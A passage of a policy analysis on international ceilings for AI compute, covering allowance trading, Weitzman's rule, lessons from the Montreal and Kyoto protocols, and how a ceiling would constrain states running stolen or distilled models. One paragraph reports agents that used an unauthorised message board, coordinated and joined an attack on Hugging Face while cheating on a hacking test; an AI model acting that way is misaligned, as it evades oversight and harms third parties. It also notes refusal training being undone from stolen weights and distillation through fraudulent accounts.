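Trade between countries is riskier. If all 193 UN members had equal ceilings, each would have an allowance of about 89,000 H100-equivalents. At a rent of $123,000 each, that allowance would be worth about $11 billion a year in the third year of the example, more than the economic output of some small states. Those states would have a strong reason to join the treaty and sell their allowances. The buyers would mostly be the United States and China, and if one bought much more than the other, the trade would create the imbalance the treaty was meant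 to prevent. Negotiators could limit how much any state may buy, or allow trade only among states that don't regard each other as rivals.

Payments for extra permits under a safety valve would have to go to an international fund or to the other members. If a state could buy the permits from its own treasury, it would in effect pay nothing, and the ceiling would not limit it. Even with outside payment, states would buy the most extra permits in a crisis. A government that believed an extra million H100-equivalents would decide a war would willingly pay $5 an hour for each, or $44 billion a year.

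Exempting medicine or public services would address the complaint that a ceiling restricts hospitals and military cyber units alike, but the exempt uses would grow too. If medicine took 5% of tokens at the start and grew as fast as everything else, by the third year it would need hardware equal to 40% of the original ceiling. Companies would also stretch the definition of medical use to cover their products, and inspectors have no reliable way to see what a chip is being used for. Reserving a fixed number of chips for public services inside the ceiling would be safer than an exemption. Hospitals would have a guaranteed minimum, and mislabelled chips would still count toward the ceiling.

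### Weitzman's rule

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a regulator should fix an amount and when it should fix a price. If the regulator knew exactly what an activity was worth, both methods would give the same result, since each price corresponds to one amount. The results differ when the regulator must decide before learning the value.

Suppose, in the example, that negotiators expect the need for hardware to double each year, but it triples. Under the fixed ceiling, the amount of hardware stays the same and the price of an hour rises to $54 instead of the expected $16, so the mistake results in lost benefits. Under the $5 fee, the price stays at $7 and the hardware in use reaches 7.7 times today's stock instead of the expected 2.3 times, which adds risk.

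Weitzman's formula compares the two mistakes. For a harmful activity it reads:

advantage of a price = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Here σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the activity's value, c is how quickly the value of one more unit falls as the amount grows, and b is how quickly the harm from one more unit rises. A price works better than a limit on the amount if c is larger than b, and worse if b is larger. Greater uncertainty makes the choice matter more but does not change which option is better.

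For computing, c is probably large when hardware is scarce. With an elasticity of one, doubling the permitted hardware halves the value of the last chip, so a ceiling set slightly too low gives up a lot of value. The size of b depends on the danger. In influence operations that target people one at a time, the millionth target adds about as much harm as the first, so b is close to zero and a fee would be better. If there is some number of AI researchers beyond which progress runs out of control, harm rises very sharply near that number, and a limit is better.

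The second argument is weaker because nobody knows where such a threshold lies, or whether it exists. If it could be anywhere from 100,000 to 100 million H100-equivalents, each extra chip adds a small chance of crossing it, and the expected harm rises smoothly. There would then be no particular reason to consider a ceiling of one million safe. Economists who applied Weitzman's rule to climate change mostly favoured prices for a related reason. Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide that has built up in the atmosphere, so one year's emissions change the danger only slightly. Research by AI systems also accumulates, and an extra month of it may matter little compared with the years before.

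On economic grounds alone, the case for putting a price on AI capacity is stronger than supporters of a ceiling might expect. But Weitzman's rule assumes that whoever faces the price cares about money and that one regulator has authority over everyone. A company would respond to a fee, while a government that charged its own cyber command would only move money between its own accounts. An international body could collect the fee, but it would be asking a great power to pay for the right to arm itself, and that power might simply pay. A limit on the number of chips is therefore better for restricting what rival states can do, even where Weitzman's rule favors a price. Within each country, governments could use auctions or fees to decide who gets the permitted chips.

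### The ozone and climate treaties

Two environmental treaties set limits on activities that industry wanted to expand. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. It is among the most successful treaties ever made. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, but it did little to restrain global emissions.

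The Montreal Protocol began with a modest target of halving the main CFCs by the end of the century. Once companies had developed substitutes, governments moved to a complete phase-out, which took effect in rich countries in 1996. The treaty made tightening easy because a two-thirds majority could adjust the limits on listed chemicals for every member without another round of ratification. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so countries that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer countries had ten extra years and a fund to cover their costs. Every UN member eventually joined.

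The protocol also had to deal with scarcity rents. The American government gave CFC makers tradable allowances, and from 1990 Congress taxed the chemicals, partly to recover the windfall producers would otherwise have made from the shortage. Higher prices attracted smugglers, who brought large quantities into the United States in the 1990s. Decades later, scientists measuring the air found that somebody was still making a banned CFC, and in 2019 they traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Inspectors of AI chips have no equally good way to detect violations.

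Members allowed exemptions, but they set them as fixed quantities and reviewed them. Asthma inhalers continued to use CFCs for years while manufacturers tested replacements. Methyl bromide, a pesticide, was a weaker case. Rich countries were supposed to have stopped using it by 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for that year covering more than a third of its original use, largely for growers of crops such as tomatoes and strawberries.

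Kyoto was much more flexible. Countries could trade allowances and earn credits by paying for cuts elsewhere. The targets applied only to richer countries, so China and India could increase their emissions without limit, and the United States never ratified the treaty. By 2012 the world's carbon dioxide emissions were about 50% higher than in 1990. Russia's and Ukraine's allowances were based on their 1990 emissions, before their industries collapsed, so they had large surpluses to sell without cutting anything. An AI treaty that gave states allowances for far more chips than they had would create the same kind of surplus.

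Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that stayed in the treaty met their targets for 2008 to 2012, though nine did so only by using the trading and credit schemes. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose far above that level. In December 2011 it announced that it would withdraw, and its environment minister put the cost of complying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada could have bought permits, but it left because they had become more expensive than withdrawing, which carried no serious penalty. A state whose AI companies had outgrown its ceiling eightfold would face the same choice with far more money at stake.

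A chip treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol's strongest tool by having governments refuse to supply any country that stayed out or left. A handful of companies control the production of advanced chips, as a few chemical companies did with CFCs. The threat would work well against most states, but less well against China if Chinese factories improved, and it could not restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

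Refrigerator makers could switch to gases that cooled just as well and did far less damage to the ozone layer, so the industry could grow while the harm shrank. AI has no equivalent substitute so far. A more efficient chip or model eases the shortage under a ceiling by letting a state run more copies, but that doesn't reduce the danger if the copies are the danger. Safer models might eventually serve as a substitute, if developers could show that running more of them did not add to the risk. Until then, treaty members would have to limit something their companies wanted more of every year, and a ceiling with a short term and a fixed review date would commit them to less than one meant to last indefinitely.

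## Whether a ceiling would constrain a state running a stolen model

A state that steals the weights of a frontier model doesn't have to train it, so a treaty that limits only training would not affect that state. The state would still need chips to run the model, so a ceiling on inference capacity would apply. Whether the ceiling would constrain the state depends mostly on how many copies of the model it wants to run.

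### What theft saves

Ord argues that stolen weights lose value as models need more computation when used. If developers stop making training runs larger and instead improve their models by having them reason for longer, a thief saves only the cost of a training run of fixed size. That cost falls about fourfold a year as chips and algorithms improve. The thief still has to pay for all the reasoning. If it runs the model as widely as companies run theirs, Ord expects the reasoning to cost much more than the training would have.

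The scale at which a state wants to run the model matters a great deal. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP on H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about 700 million chip-hours, or $1.4 billion at $2 an hour. Running it for a year would cost $2.1 million on 120 chips (less than a six-hundredth of the training cost), $175 million on 10,000 chips, and $88 billion on five million. Ord's argument is therefore right for a state that wants to run the model across its whole economy, but the running costs would hardly deter one that wants a few thousand copies.

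A state that steals a model also saves more than the cost of training it. A developer pays for failed experiments and for the researchers who learn from them, and the work takes months or years. Theft saves that time too, which a government cannot recover by spending more, even though it can often find another billion dollars.

Heavy reasoning does make a ceiling more useful, though, because each task ties up more chips.

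### The smallest installation

A model with 2 trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the model but would have no memory left for the text it is processing.

The open-weight model Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, offers a check on this estimate. According to the chip maker AMD (2026), it has 2.78 trillion parameters but takes up only 1.56 terabytes, because most of its weights are 4-bit numbers. The model uses about 103 billion weights for each token. Most of its weights are in 896 blocks called experts. It selects 16 at a time, but different tokens need different experts, so all 896 have to stay in memory.

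Twenty H100s would have enough memory for those weights, but Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) reports using 32, because the model's internal dimensions have to divide evenly among the chips. Renting those 32 costs $64 an hour. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a minimum of eight of Nvidia's newer B300s, which have barely enough memory for the model.

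Serving one user with a single copy takes over a hundred times as much chip time per token as running a large service. In vLLM's tests, eight chips of that generation produced 111 tokens a second for one user, while a large service could get more than 2,000 tokens a second from each chip. But even 32 H100s are only 0.003% of a national ceiling of a million.

A limit on small clusters would be more relevant here than a national total. The MIRI agreement would require monitoring of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1.28 terabytes. Kimi K3 needs more memory than that, so a state running it secretly on one cluster would break the rule. But inspectors would have little chance of finding a site that small.

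### Three uses

The earlier formula gave about ten copies per H100-equivalent for a model with 100 billion active parameters, with each copy writing 50 tokens a second. Kimi K3 has almost exactly that many active parameters. If vLLM's figure of 2,000 tokens counts only output, it comes to about 800 tokens a second per H100-equivalent, compared with 500 in the formula's example. Ten copies per H100-equivalent is therefore a reasonable estimate for a large, efficient service, but long contexts can reduce the number to one or fewer.

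The table applies both ratios to three uses of a stolen model.

| Use | Running copies | H100-equivalents at ten copies each | At one copy each | Share of a ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated group of agents | 1,200 | 120 | 1,200 | 0.01–0.1% |
| Automated researchers | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1–10% |
| Economy-wide deployment | 50 million | 5 million | 50 million | 5 to 50 times the ceiling |

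The number of agents comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test, and many had received impossible tasks. They divided the work among themselves and achieved things none could have managed alone. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

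The figure of 1,200 agents is a total for 8 to 13 July. OpenAI launched them in batches and many stopped on 12 July, so fewer may have been running at any one time. But METR describes the transcripts as extremely long, which makes the estimate of 120 chips look low. Even 1,200 chips running for five days would cost only $288,000 at $2 per chip per hour.

A hundred thousand automated researchers would far outnumber any AI company's research staff, but they would also need computing power for experiments. If 10,000 chips ran the researchers, the whole research programme would need 65,000 to 120,000 chips, including those for experiments and generating training data, in the proportions that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects for the leading company. If each chip ran only one copy of the model, the programme would need roughly the whole ceiling of a million chips, or more.

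Economy-wide deployment is harder to define. Fifty million copies would be one for every two workers in a workforce of 100 million. For another sense of scale, Google processed an average of about 1.2 billion tokens a second in May 2026. At 500 tokens a second per chip, a model of this size would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents to generate that many. Google needs fewer because many of its tokens are prompts or come from smaller models, but it is only one company.

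The hardware figures at ten copies each are lower bounds at today's efficiency. They leave out spare capacity for busy hours and the ordinary processors on which agents run their tools. Copies may also need to work faster. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* measures about 77 tokens a second for Moonshot's newer model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes that model as a further-trained version of K3. At 77 tokens a second, the group of agents would need about 190 chips and the researchers about 16,000. A stolen frontier model might also use many more weights per token than Kimi does.

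### What a ceiling would have to rely on

For a ceiling to stop any of these uses, the permitted chips must be too few for it, even after the government takes chips from other work. Hidden and foreign chips must not make up the difference, and the model must not become cheap enough to fit within what remains. In symbols, the state can carry out the use if

d × N + h + f ≥ X ÷ g

N is the ceiling, d is the share of it that the government can divert from other work, h is the hidden capacity, and f is the capacity the government can use abroad. X is the hardware needed today for the intended use of the model, and g is the factor by which the hardware needed to run the model has fallen.

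The table judges each premise for a ceiling of a million H100-equivalents.

| Premise | 1,200 agents | 100,000 researchers | Economy-wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted capacity is below what the use needs | False | False, except with long contexts or many experiments | True today |
| The state cannot displace civilian work | False | Probably false | False, but displacement cannot provide enough |
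| Hidden or foreign capacity cannot fill the gap | False | Doubtful | Mostly true |
| The model does not get cheaper to run | False, but irrelevant | False | False, and decisive within two years |

To stop 1,200 agents, a ceiling would have to be below 120 chips, which no country would accept. To stop the researchers by hardware alone, it would have to be below 10,000, the minimum allowance considered earlier for states with almost no AI industry. Including their experiments would raise the figure to between 65,000 and 120,000 chips, still less than a tenth of China's present stock and at most 1% of America's.

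Of the three, a high ceiling could stop only economy-wide deployment, and that depends on how negotiators divide the total. Under the rule that gave the United States and China equal ceilings of 7 million chips, either country could run 50 million copies, which would take 5 million chips at ten copies per chip.

### Displacing other work

The main objection to relying on a ceiling is that it limits how many chips a country has but not which model they run. A state that steals a better model can load it onto chips that had been running a worse one. Its declared chip total doesn't change, so inspectors who count every chip correctly will find no violation.

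To run a group of 1,200 agents, the government would need at most about a thousandth of the permitted chips, and customers would barely notice. A research programme of 120,000 chips would take 12% of the permitted total. With the price elasticity of one used earlier, computing would become about 14% more expensive for everybody else. If each chip could otherwise earn $16 an hour, the price reached in the third year of the frozen ceiling, the programme would cost the country $17 billion a year in lost services. That is a large sum for an AI company but only around 2% of the American defence budget.

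Governments also have the power to do this. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the American government to require companies to fill defence orders first. The Chinese government can pressure its companies more directly.

If the state deployed the stolen model across its economy, the model would do much the same work as the domestic models it replaced. A bank that used a domestic model to review contracts, for example, would use the stolen one instead. The state would get better answers from the same hardware, and few people would object. The ceiling would still limit the state to about ten million copies, but it would not stop the state from using the better model.

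A ceiling forces the government to trade off the research programme against civilian services. Without one, it could buy more chips and have both. This matters only if the programme takes a large part of the total. If it took half, prices would double for everyone else, and foreign governments would hear companies complaining. At a ceiling of 50,000, even the smaller estimate for the research programme would exceed the limit, though the state could still run the researchers with fewer experiments.

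The alternative is to control which models the chips run. Scher and Thiergart note that this would require inspectors to know about all inference and monitor it. Their most promising suggestion is to keep a model's weights inside one closely guarded data centre and monitor how they are used there. This plan fails against a state that has stolen the weights, because it can run its copy elsewhere.

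The proposed limit on communication between groups of chips might help a little, because operators would need a supervised fast connection to load a new model. Inspectors would then know that the model had changed, but not whether the new one was stolen. To find out, they would have to compare its weights with the victim's, which the victim would be unlikely to want to share with an international inspectorate. A technician could also bypass the connection by carrying in the 1.56 terabytes on a pocket-sized drive.

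Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing models that refuse to help violate international agreements. That could restrain a state using its own approved model, but it would do little to restrain one running a stolen model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that anyone with a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

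### Hidden and foreign chips

The group of agents would easily fit in a hidden site. The researchers might too, since Koopmanschap and Barten consider 10,000 H100-equivalents about the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. A hidden site of 100,000 would cover most of the programme, including experiments, but would be difficult to conceal. It would add only 2% of the five million needed for economy-wide deployment, and services for tens of millions of people would also be hard to keep secret.

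Foreign chips are easier to get than hidden ones. A front company can rent 120 H100s for $240 an hour. The American licensing rule of November 2026 would matter for a larger Chinese programme, but fourteen foreign data centres, each just below the rule's limit of about 760 H100 equivalents, could still supply 10,000 between them. Counting rented chips against the renter's state, as proposed earlier, would close this gap only if providers knew who their customers really were.

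The state might hesitate to run the stolen model on rented machines, since a cloud provider or a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights or recognise the model. It has more reason for caution if the model is unique and unreleased than if the owner already sells it. The state could also run the stolen model at home and move its ordinary work abroad, which would free just as many chips without exposing the weights.

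### A model that gets cheaper to run

Running a stolen model would probably take a lot of engineering work at first. vLLM supported Kimi K3 on the day of its release, but only after Moonshot had shared the design in advance and engineers from several companies had rewritten large parts of the software. A thief who obtained only the weights would have to reconstruct the design and adapt the software alone. The thief might also steal the necessary knowledge. RAND, an American research organisation, notes in a follow-up study that a company can keep weights on a few secure servers, whereas ideas about algorithms also leak through conversations, documents and visible screens.

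Once the model works, the cost of running it can fall quickly. vLLM's engineers used a small model to predict several tokens ahead and had Kimi K3 check them all at once. This raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on sixteen chips. The gain should be smaller in a busy service, where the chips have less spare arithmetic capacity to check the predictions. Newer hardware and ordinary software improvements would lower the cost further.

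Suppose the number of chips needed to run a model falls threefold a year, as in the earlier example of drift. A state with a ceiling of a million chips and another 100,000 hidden could not deploy 50 million copies today, because it would need five million chips. After about sixteen months, it would need 1.1 million, which it would already have, so the ceiling would no longer stop it.

### What theft adds to an open-weight model

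A state can get a very capable model without stealing one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago the best public closed model reached the score of the best open-weight one. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier. The gap grows each day until a developer releases a better open-weight model.

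Other measures mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the gap on its index of general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. AISI put the gap on hacking tests at four to seven months for models released in the first half of the year, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which may make some open-weight models look better than they are.

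A thief could also take an unreleased model. Raschka acknowledges that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Theft would therefore gain the thief at least the three months on Raschka's measure, and possibly more than a year if the best internal model is well ahead of the public ones.

How much that lead matters depends on the use. An influence campaign probably needs many adequate messages more than it needs the latest model. For hacking, open-weight models are already useful and cheap. AISI had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that cost an estimated $46 per run, did not complete the attack but got as far as a closed model released seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI reported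 that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet distributed.

A stolen model's lead over a downloadable one is most valuable in AI research, because a better model could help build better successors. In this field too, theft changes the quality of each copy more than the number of copies. A state with a million chips can run about ten million copies of either model if the two are the same size, so a ceiling restricts it equally whether it steals a model or downloads one.

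### How well companies protect their weights

The standard reference on theft is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024. A summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct attack methods. The report rates defences on five levels. The first stops amateurs, the third stops more capable criminal groups and some insiders, and the fifth is for a company that a major state has made a top target.

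No company publishes its security level. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing the second level and moving towards the third, and that the most advanced companies were perhaps doing some work on the fourth. This is one expert's impression, and companies may have improved since. But a treaty's drafters would be unwise to assume that a determined great power could not steal the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which describes defences meant to withstand the most capable states, is still in its first revision.

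Better security would do more than a national ceiling to prevent the smallest uses of a stolen frontier model, since it could stop the theft itself. But once the weights are stolen, the owner cannot recall them, while a limit on chips would still apply. Security also does nothing about models whose developers publish the weights.

### Taking a model's abilities through its answers

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a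 new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and collected its models' output, according to Just Security. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, including those three. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

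These accusations come from competitors and a rival government, but they are detailed. Anthropic traced some accounts to named researchers and caught MiniMax before it released the model it was training. If the accusations are right, open-weight models are so close behind partly because their developers learned from the closed ones. Moonshot, which makes the best open-weight models, is on both lists.

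Distillation through an API also uses the victim's chips to run the large model, and those chips count against another country's ceiling. Anthropic argues that extraction at this scale still needs advanced chips, which supports the export controls it favours. A rough calculation supports that argument only in part. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain 32 billion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 80 minutes on 10,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. Reinforcement learning would take much more hardware, since the new model has to generate many attempts of its own. Anthropic says some of the prompts appeared designed to support that kind of training.

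### Shrinking a stolen model

A state that stole the weights could distil the model more easily than a customer could. It would need no fraudulent accounts, nobody could block it, and it could record the probability of every possible next token as well as the one chosen. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, generating a trillion tokens from the stolen model would take a little over two days. Training a student model with 10 billion active parameters on that text would take another four hours and use 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A national ceiling would not affect a training run of that size, and the MIRI agreement would require approval for it but would not ban it outright.

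The student model would need a tenth of the computation for each token. At a hundred copies per chip, 100,000 researchers would need 1,000 chips, and 50 million copies would need 500,000. A ceiling of a million chips would then prevent none of the three uses. If the total number of parameters also fell by a factor of ten, the student would fit on one of the newest chips and stay below the MIRI agreement's cluster limit.

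But these copies would be less capable than the original. In the benchmark comparison described earlier, models trained with a tenth as much computation needed an estimated four or five times as much computation to match the larger ones on hard science questions. A student trained by a stronger model should do better, but it could still lose much of its computational advantage on difficult work. Distillation would therefore weaken the ceiling more for routine services than for AI research.

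A smaller student also risks losing the advantage that made the theft worthwhile. If shrinking the model loses more than about three months of progress on Raschka's measure, the student is no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the state could have downloaded and distilled legally. A state that wants to use abilities beyond those of any open-weight model across its whole economy may therefore have to run something close to the full stolen model. A ceiling would restrict that more than any of the alternatives, until running the model took less compute.
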